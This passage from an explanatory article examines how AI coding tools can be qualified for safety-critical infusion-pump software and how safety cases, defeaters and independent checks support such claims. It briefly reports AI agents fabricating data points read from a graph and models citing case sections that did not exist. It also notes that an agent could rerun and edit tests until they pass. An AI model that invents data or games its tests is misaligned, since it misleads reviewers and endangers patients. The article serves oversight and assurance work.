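| Reviews the code in place of a person | The tests, for some errors | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TCL2 or TCL3 |
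| Reviews the code, and its approval justifies skipping required tests | Probably nothing | Criterion 2, TQL-4 | TCL3 |

Using the AI to draft code adds the least to the qualification burden, even though its output ends up in the pump. But to "fully verify" that code, the manufacturer must do everything the standard would require if a person had written it. If the manufacturer skipped that work, the AI would fall under criterion 1 and need qualification at TQL-1, the strictest level.

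AI-written tests never run on the ward, so they can't insert a defect into the product, but they can fail to catch one. If an engineer checks each input and expected result against the requirement, the AI that writes the tests needs no qualification. If nobody does, the manufacturer is relying on that AI. It may also lose its grounds for leaving the code generator unqualified, because those tests were part of the verification. When one model writes both the code and the tests, the manufacturer can't use either as a reason not to scrutinize the other.

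An AI reviewer that adds comments before a person's full review needs no qualification, because the manufacturer isn't relying on it. If the AI replaces the person, it needs qualification unless someone verifies its output. When the AI reports no problems, the only way to verify that result is to review the code again.

Using the AI's approval to skip a required test raises the qualification burden further. If the AI reviewer reports that the routine handles every input and the manufacturer then cancels the tests of unusual inputs, nobody will test the routine with a not-a-number (NaN) value.

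An AI reviewer of level A software could need only TQL-5, which makes sense if several other checks remain and they tend to catch different defects. But the criteria apply to one tool at a time, and the same model might write the pump's code, its tests and its review. A company could meet the criteria for each tool and still have checks that miss the same defects.

### Why a language model is hard to qualify

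Even at TQL-5, a company following DO-330 is expected to explain how it ensures that a tool is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, according to another paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so one may flag a defect on one run and miss it on the next. Slides from a June workshop by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, describe this as a poor fit with qualification.

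A manufacturer might remove most of this variation by running the model on its own machines with fixed settings. But repeatable output would give little assurance if renaming a variable changed the model's verdict, because qualification tests cover a small sample of inputs and people need a reason to expect similar behaviour on the rest.

*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that every new version of a tool needs requalification, which is slow and expensive. The FAA expects a company to analyse the impact of any change to a qualified tool, but a vendor may not disclose what it changed in a model. The company could freeze an open-weight model, but it would then give up later improvements. Conventional tools have a milder form of this problem. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches code for errors, a new release may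 need requalification if it changes what the program can do.

Qualifying a language model at TQL-4 would also require a description of everything the tool does, which nobody can supply for a general-purpose model. A narrow use at TQL-5 looks more feasible, because the manufacturer could specify one task, such as flagging any comparison that mishandles not-a-number values, and measure how often the model misses planted examples.

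Such a measurement needs a large sample. If the model misses a share p of defects, the chance that it catches all n independent test cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a perfect score on n cases gives 95% confidence that

miss rate < 3/n (approximately)

If a checker misses none of 300 planted defects, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its miss rate at 1%, with 95% confidence. Tan, who cites this rule, stresses that such guarantees hold only for a fixed configuration and under stated sampling assumptions. The manufacturer would therefore have to repeat the test after a vendor update, and the bound would be too low if the planted defects were easier to find than real ones.

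### Can the manufacturer verify the output instead?

Many engineers would say that a model does not need to be qualified if something else verifies its output. EASA (2026) largely agrees in a paper prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities. Under its approach, AI tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not need qualification. If a company relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool must be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

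In Tan's demonstration, a structural analysis of an aircraft wing spar, an AI wrote a program that defined the part's shape. The program entered the analysis only after passing 23 deterministic checks. The calculated stresses later looked favourable, but an engineer still had to judge them because there was too little evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough. Tan, the sole author, doesn't claim that the demonstration establishes structural safety.

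Later checks don't remove the need to qualify an AI generator when none of them would reliably find its error. For example, if the AI drafts the pump's specification and gets the flow cap wrong, the tests and proofs inherit the mistake. Tan makes the same point about sound checkers, whose verdicts apply only to the formal statement they check.

Verification also shifts some of the qualification burden to the verifier. The ESBMC survey notes that ESBMC must be qualified before an aviation project can rely on its results without checking them independently. Verification may still be worthwhile if the verifier is a small proof checker, which is much easier to qualify than a language model. If the verifier is a second language model, the manufacturer faces the same difficulties in qualifying it as with the first.

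### What regulators and engineers accept so far

EASA is still developing its wider guidance on AI. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, with comments open until August 12. Its conference paper adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people also need training, clear responsibility and a workable way to override the system. The ELISA slides, by contrast, call for a human in the loop until the qualification standard is updated. The two positions are compatible if the human actually verifies the output.

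New standards may settle some of this. ELISA lists a draft of ISO 22440 with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and a scope statement from the British standards body BSI covers the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. The aviation draft ED-324/ARP6983, which its committees planned to publish by the end of 2026, concerns machine-learning components in aviation systems, so it may not help much with an assistant that writes ordinary code.

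*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, October 2026) describes a coding assistant for car software that shows what careful practice can look like in the meantime. Amazon Web Services and the car-parts maker Aumovio built it with separate functions to generate, edit and verify code. Developers can run the verify function themselves on any code, because a check that the agent can skip is not reliable.

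Nine developers tried the assistant on real projects for two weeks. Verify received four of the ten votes for most-used function and the other two functions received three each, a difference too small to mean much. The developers also ran it on code that people had written. One of the nine said the assistant's output always met the rules, and five said it did most of the time.

The study is most useful for qualification as an example of a misleading score. The best model's C code broke an average of 1.22 coding rules per function, compared with 2.45 for production code written by humans. Zinovyeva and colleagues don't conclude that the AI's code was better, because their checker looked for text patterns and gave better scores to code that repeated every safety check locally. The engineers often left out a check because another part of the program already guaranteed the condition. The models'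 prompts also included the scoring rules. If a manufacturer qualified a generator on such a score, it would mostly learn that the generator can imitate the patterns.

Zinovyeva and colleagues say that production use requires established code-checking tools and that qualified engineers must review everything the assistant produces. They also warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family may miss the same defect. Under ISO 26262, this risk would be a reason to doubt a high rating for error detection.

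Proposed guidance for nuclear-quality scientific software goes further and requires the independent reviewer to be human, though AI agents may criticise a change before review. Bhave, Simon and colleagues proposed it in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (May 2026). They work at Idaho National Laboratory on a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through fusion reactors. The laboratory develops the program to NQA-1, a quality standard for the US nuclear industry.

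The researchers tried the approach on two new comparisons between the program and published experiments. In one, the agent left out a term for tritium released as radiation damage heals, repeating an ambiguity in the paper it was working from. Human review and testing found the omission, which automated checks alone did not catch. In the other, the agent invented some of the data points it was asked to read off a graph, and the researchers had to read them by hand. Two cases can't establish how often a person would catch such errors, but both show why the reviewer needs to examine the agent's sources as well as its output.

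Bhave and colleagues also ask whether NQA-1 should treat coding agents as controlled tools, with qualification and version control. They see little value in version control, because the same version may not reproduce its output, but they suggest recording which version contributed to each change. Their position is defensible while a person verifies everything the agent writes, but it would be much harder to justify if the agent's approval replaced a check.

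Under their proposal, the person directing the agent counts as the author of the code, however much of it the agent wrote, and someone else must do the independent review. An engineer who prompts an AI to write the pump's dose-limiting routine and then reads the result carefully would still be checking their own work.

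## Building a safety case for the whole pipeline

A regulator can't judge from test results, proofs and review records alone whether the pump's routine may run on a patient. A safety case connects these documents in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates infusion pumps, is among the authorities that promote them today, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025).

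### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, a *claim* is a true-or-false statement about the system or its surroundings. *Evidence* is a record of something people observed, such as a test report. An *argument* explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, establishes a larger claim. Many arguments also need a sideclaim, such as that a list of hazards is complete.

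A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt any of these. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, for example when the test report turns out to describe last month's code. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a test in which the pump gives an overdose.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, meaning the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims and the sideclaim are. This is often impossible early in a project. In that case, they suggest adding a sideclaim to note only that something is missing, and leaving it unsupported so that nobody forgets the gap.

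### A compact case for the pump

Suppose the manufacturer has corrected the specification to include concentration. The top claim is that in stated use, the released code never commands a flow that would exceed the prescribed maximum dose per hour. "Stated use" means one drug, one bag at a time, and bags from the pharmacy's approved list. The claim needs four subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
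| Specification: any flow it permits keeps the dose within the maximum | Before seeing the specification, a pharmacist and an engineer work out the right flow for 20 combinations of request, maximum dose and bag. The specification accepts their answers and rejects 20 wrong ones |
| Code: it meets the specification for every permitted input | A machine-checked proof, a test suite and a code review |
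| Build: the program in the pump behaves as the code does | A comparison of compiler settings and library versions with an approved list, and the same tests run again on the pump's processor |
| Operation: the routine receives the right maximum dose and concentration, and only its output reaches the motor | Trials with swapped, unscanned and mislabelled bags, power-cut tests, and a search of the code for every command to the motor |

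The argument is that the routine receives the right maximum and concentration, the specification permits only safe flows for those values, the code and the build meet the specification, and no other command reaches the motor. This also resolves the ambiguity in "per hour". If the flow is within the limit at every moment, the total over any sixty minutes and the average over a day are also within it, as long as the prescription stays the same.

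The build step is not deductive, because the compiled program can pass every test on the pump's processor and still differ from the source code on an untested input. The manufacturer should mark that gap in the safety case, and could narrow it with a validator that compares the compiled program with the source.

The whole argument also needs a sideclaim that no other fault in the code could cause an overdose in stated use. A hazard analysis can support this, and it should include numbers too large for the processor to handle. The top claim covers only the code, so a loose tube that lets the drug run freely would not contradict it. The manufacturer therefore needs a larger safety case for the whole pump.

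### What "AI wrote it" and "a person checked it" add

Neither phrase appears in the evidence column, and a simple calculation shows why. Good evidence is much more likely to turn up when a claim is true than when it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend thinking about this difference, and one measure they describe is

weight = (P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) ÷ (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))

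Evidence has zero weight when it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. If AI writes all of the manufacturer's code, it wrote both the correct and the incorrect routines, so "AI wrote it" has zero weight. A measured record of how often the model gets similar routines right would be evidence, because it gives the assessor a starting confidence. The case should also name the model so the assessor can identify other stages that might share its mistakes.

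The statement "A person checked it" would also have a weight of zero if the person approved everything. In the experiment on AI-written assertions, programmers accepted 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones, so an approval had a weight of only 0.18. If an engineer who first works out the dose accepted 98% of correct specifications and 10% of wrong ones, that engineer's approval would have a weight of 0.81. The case should therefore record what the person did, which documents they started from, and how often that kind of check has caught planted errors.

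The same question exposes a weakness in many test reports. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if failures along the way are ignored, so the claim should be that it passed them in succession with no other failures. A coding agent that is allowed to rerun and edit its tests until they pass will nearly always deliver a clean report, so the pump's report should list every run and every change to an expected result.

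### Attacking the claim that the checks are independent

The code subclaim rests on a proof, a test suite and a review. If the manufacturer wants credit for having several checks, the case needs an explicit sideclaim that the checks don't tend to miss the same defects. "The checks are independent" is too vague to test. A better version for the tests and the review is "Of the code defects that the tests miss, the review catches at least half."

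Three undercutting defeaters are obvious, and each needs different evidence to answer it.

*The checks share a specification.* The proof, the tests and the review may all assume the specification is correct, so more tests or a second AI model would not address this defeater. The manufacturer could put the old flow cap back into a copy of the specification, run the pipeline, and see whether any check detects it. If at least one does because its expected results come from the original requirement, the manufacturer has some evidence against the defeater. If none does, the specification subclaim must rest entirely on the pharmacist's and engineer's examples.

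*The checks share a model.* The same AI system may have written the code and the tests and drafted the review, so the manufacturer needs to know what each check misses on the same set of defects, preferably ones the model has really made. Suppose the tests miss 20 of 100 such defects, and the review catches 11 of those 20, or 55%. With only 20 defects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 77%, which is too wide to confirm the sideclaim. The manufacturer can either test with more defects or claim only that the review catches at least 30% of what the tests miss.

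*The AI's summary guided the reviewer.* A reviewer who reads the summary first may look only for confirmation. A log showing that the reviewer wrote down the hazards and calculated the dose before opening the summary would partly answer this. Stronger evidence would come from a trial that gives half the reviewers a summary omitting a planted defect and the other half no summary. If both groups catch about the same share of the planted defects, and there are enough reviews to reveal a real difference, the defeater is much weaker.

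If the manufacturer can't answer one of these defeaters, the code may still be correct, but the assessor should drop the sideclaim and give the code subclaim only as much confidence as the best single check justifies.

### Testing and proof as two legs of one argument

A *multi-legged* argument supports one claim in two or more ways, in the hope that a flaw in one leg won't affect the others. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a simplified example to work out how much confidence a second leg adds. The claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands. One leg is a run of thousands of realistic tests without a failure, and the other is a proof that the system meets its specification.

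The testing leg depends on an oracle to judge the results, and the proof leg depends on a specification, either of which could be wrong. Littlewood and Wright make the pessimistic assumption that every system passes its tests if the oracle is wrong and passes verification if the specification is wrong. They also allow doubt about the oracle and doubt about the specification to be dependent, since people who misunderstand a requirement may get both wrong.

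That link can matter more than the size of either doubt. In one version of the example, there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong, and the proof never passes a faulty system if the specification is correct. The two legs together leave 0.02% doubt about the claim if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8% if it is always wrong in that case.

Littlewood and Wright's most encouraging example starts with a 35% chance that the specification is wrong and a 50% chance that the oracle is wrong. Either leg alone leaves 12% doubt, and both together leave 4.5%. They describe the two doubts as positively correlated, but under their listed probabilities, the oracle is more likely to be right when the specification is wrong. The opposite is more plausible for a real project. The table's other two rows apply their formula to the same starting doubts with a different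 correlation.

| How the oracle relates to the specification | Proof alone | Tests alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely to be right when the specification is wrong (published example) | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Unrelated | 12% | 13% | 6.9% |
| More likely to be wrong when the specification is wrong | 12% | 13% | 9.1% |

In the published example, the second leg removes almost two thirds of the doubt, but it would remove only about a quarter if the link ran the other way. Taking the pump's expected test results from the requirement instead of the specification would weaken the link.

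Littlewood and Wright also found that favorable evidence can reduce confidence. In one example, an assessor starts out 80% confident in the claim. A successful proof alone raises this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone raise it to 99.96%. But adding the proof to the tests lowers confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%.

The reason is that a successful proof makes the assessor doubt the specification. This assessor believes that a system built to a correct specification has only about a 1% chance of being free of faults, so a proof should usually fail if the specification is correct, but it always succeeds if the specification is wrong. Success is therefore about 118 times more likely with a wrong specification, and the assessor's doubt about the specification rises from 0.03% to almost 4%. In this example, a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so the tests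 lose most of their value too.

Passing tests alone can also reduce confidence. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because an oracle that never detects failures becomes a better explanation for the results.

Littlewood and Wright admit that some of these starting beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts hold similar ones. Their pessimistic assumptions probably exaggerate the effect. Still, when an AI system proves a difficult routine correct at the first attempt, it is reasonable to suspect that the specification would accept anything. The manufacturer can test this by breaking the routine on purpose. If the proof then fails, an overly permissive specification is no longer a good explanation for the original success.

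### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the product, so they may look for evidence in its favour and stop when they have enough. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, note that this bias has contributed to severe accidents. Feakins and colleagues describe the result as "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They also discuss an objection from Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment and argues that safety cases for advanced AI have bad "epistemic effects", and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead.

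Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of development until the system goes out of use. That fairly describes good practice, but a manufacturer under pressure to ship can still write the argument in the final week.

Defeater-based methods offer a better reply because they make looking for faults part of building the case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team write a *countercase*, which tries to prove that the top claim is false. For the pump, the team would try to show that the code can exceed the dose cap in stated use, perhaps after a nurse changes the bag without scanning it. One sound example would be enough to disprove the claim. Barrett and colleagues recommend including challengers from outside the developer. They also suggest prioritizing defeaters by their likely effect on the case, the chance that they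 are justified, and the effort needed to resolve them.

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who had worked on real safety or assurance cases. All used some kind of review to gain confidence, 12 used defeaters, and nine used checklists. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system, and 13 viewed such methods negatively. Some worried that people would trust a number more than they should. The researchers recruited from their own professional contacts, so the proportions may be different elsewhere.

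One participant's organisation had written a safety case for each release of its product. When it first searched systematically for doubts, it found about 25 problems that nobody had seen before, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, without a comparison group, but it's encouraging that the search found problems the earlier safety cases had missed.

The participants also described difficulties with defeaters. Nobody knows when to stop looking for them. Some people remove defeaters from the case once they have answered them, while others keep them as a record. A team can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, so it could raise dozens of weak objections and look thorough by rebutting them all.

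Using two separate teams would give the manufacturer a rough stopping rule. If one team finds 12 valid defeaters, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, they have found 14 between them. The overlap suggests a total of about 15 (12 × 10 ÷ 8). This estimate assumes that the teams search independently, so the true total is probably higher if they share a blind spot.

### When AI drafts or reviews the case

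A safety case is long and full of cross-references, so teams may want an AI system to write it. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had an agent search a company's files and draft 70 cases about the cybersecurity of a wildfire monitoring system. Of the 356 items of evidence in the drafts, 307 (86%) cited a document. The other 49 may be useful as a list of gaps in the company's records.

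Ikhwantri and colleagues stress that this figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. A draft for the pump could cite the right test report even if the report's expected results came from a wrong specification.

AI reviewers can find claims that lack support. Yu and colleagues had four models produce 960 reviews of four cases, one of them for a pump that gives patients painkillers on demand. That case claimed, with no support, that "overinfusion" was mitigated. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the gap and suggested adding infusion tests or a hazard analysis. But missing support is easy to spot. A claim about dose that rests on a proof about flow would be a harder test, because the argument looks complete.

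All four models also sometimes made things up, for example by citing parts that the case didn't contain. Their ratings of the same cases agreed about as much as chance would produce. Yu and colleagues had no list of known flaws, so they couldn't measure what share of the flaws the models caught, and one person rated the quality of all the reviews. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

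AI can also suggest defeaters, but people disagree about which suggestions are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two experts' scores for 171 AI-written defeaters, which concerned a car's cruise control and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The experts' agreement ranged from moderate to slightly worse than chance. They gave the stated reason the same score for only 42 of 75 cruise-control defeaters. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to score defeaters, using those on which the experts had agreed. Its scores are consistent, but they may still be wrong for defeaters on which experts disagree.

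*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, by NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025), reviewed 14 earlier works and concluded that none had shown these uses of AI to be effective. Several had tested whether a model could reproduce published examples, which were much smaller than a real safety case and may have been in the model's training data. Supervising an AI's argument is a different task from writing one, and Graydon and Lehman point out that nobody knows how well people do it. They suggest comparing AI with simpler help, such as a checklist of common defeaters. The later studies of drafting, reviewing and scoring don't make that comparison.

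Until somebody does, suggesting defeaters looks like the safest use, because a bad suggestion takes up some of the pump engineers' time, while a good one could prevent an overdose. But the engineers shouldn't treat an AI's failure to find a defeater as evidence that none exists. In one test that Graydon and Lehman describe, a model fully matched only a little more than half of the defeaters that people had already found.

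If the model that wrote the pump's code also drafts its safety case, the shared-model defeater also applies to the case. The manufacturer should record which parts AI drafted, because readers may not be able to tell later. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that AI-generated and human-written cases can be hard to distinguish.

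### What lapses when something changes

Some of the evidence in the pump's safety case is about this particular routine, and some is about the people and tools that produced it. If the manufacturer later switches to another AI model, a proof of the released code remains valid, but the old model's measured error rate is weak evidence of how reliable the new model's code will be.

| What changes | What lapses | What survives |
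|---|---|---|
| The model that writes code or tests | Its measured error rate, and the overlap between checks | The proof and test results for unchanged code |
| The AI reviewer's model or prompt | Its catch rate, and its overlap with the tests | Earlier reviews of unchanged code |
| The specification | The proof, and any examples, expected test results and reviews that the change affects | The check of compiler settings |
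| The reviewer policy, such as letting low-risk changes skip human review | The human catch rate, for changes under the new policy | Reviews under the old policy |

Small changes can do more damage than they seem to. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a team has thoroughly validated its test oracle on the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed "a little". That validation has no value for the changed requirements unless the team knows more about how the oracle works. Likewise, nobody can tell by reading a reworded prompt whether the AI reviewer will still detect a not-a-number value.

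The manufacturer may not know that a model has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that suppliers can update their models without notice, so nobody can assume that a configuration is still the one assessors approved. Running the same set of planted defects through the pipeline every week would expose many such changes. The set should stay private so that it doesn't end up in a model's training data.

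Somebody also has to notice which parts of the case a change affects. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, stating who found it and how, which version it applies to, why it matters, what people did about it, what risk remains, and what should trigger another review. For the pump's shared-model defeater, the triggers would include a new model, a new prompt and any defect that both the tests and the review had missed. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies but haven't yet tested them with users, so it's unclear whether busy teams would keep them up to date.

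Six of the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed wanted a "live" case that people update as the system changes, including after release. For the pump, that means tracking changes in the hospital as well as in the software. If the pharmacy starts stocking a new strength of bag, the proof may already cover it, but the trials with barcodes and mislabelled bags do not. Even though the code hasn't changed, the operation subclaim then needs new evidence before the first of those bags reaches a ward.
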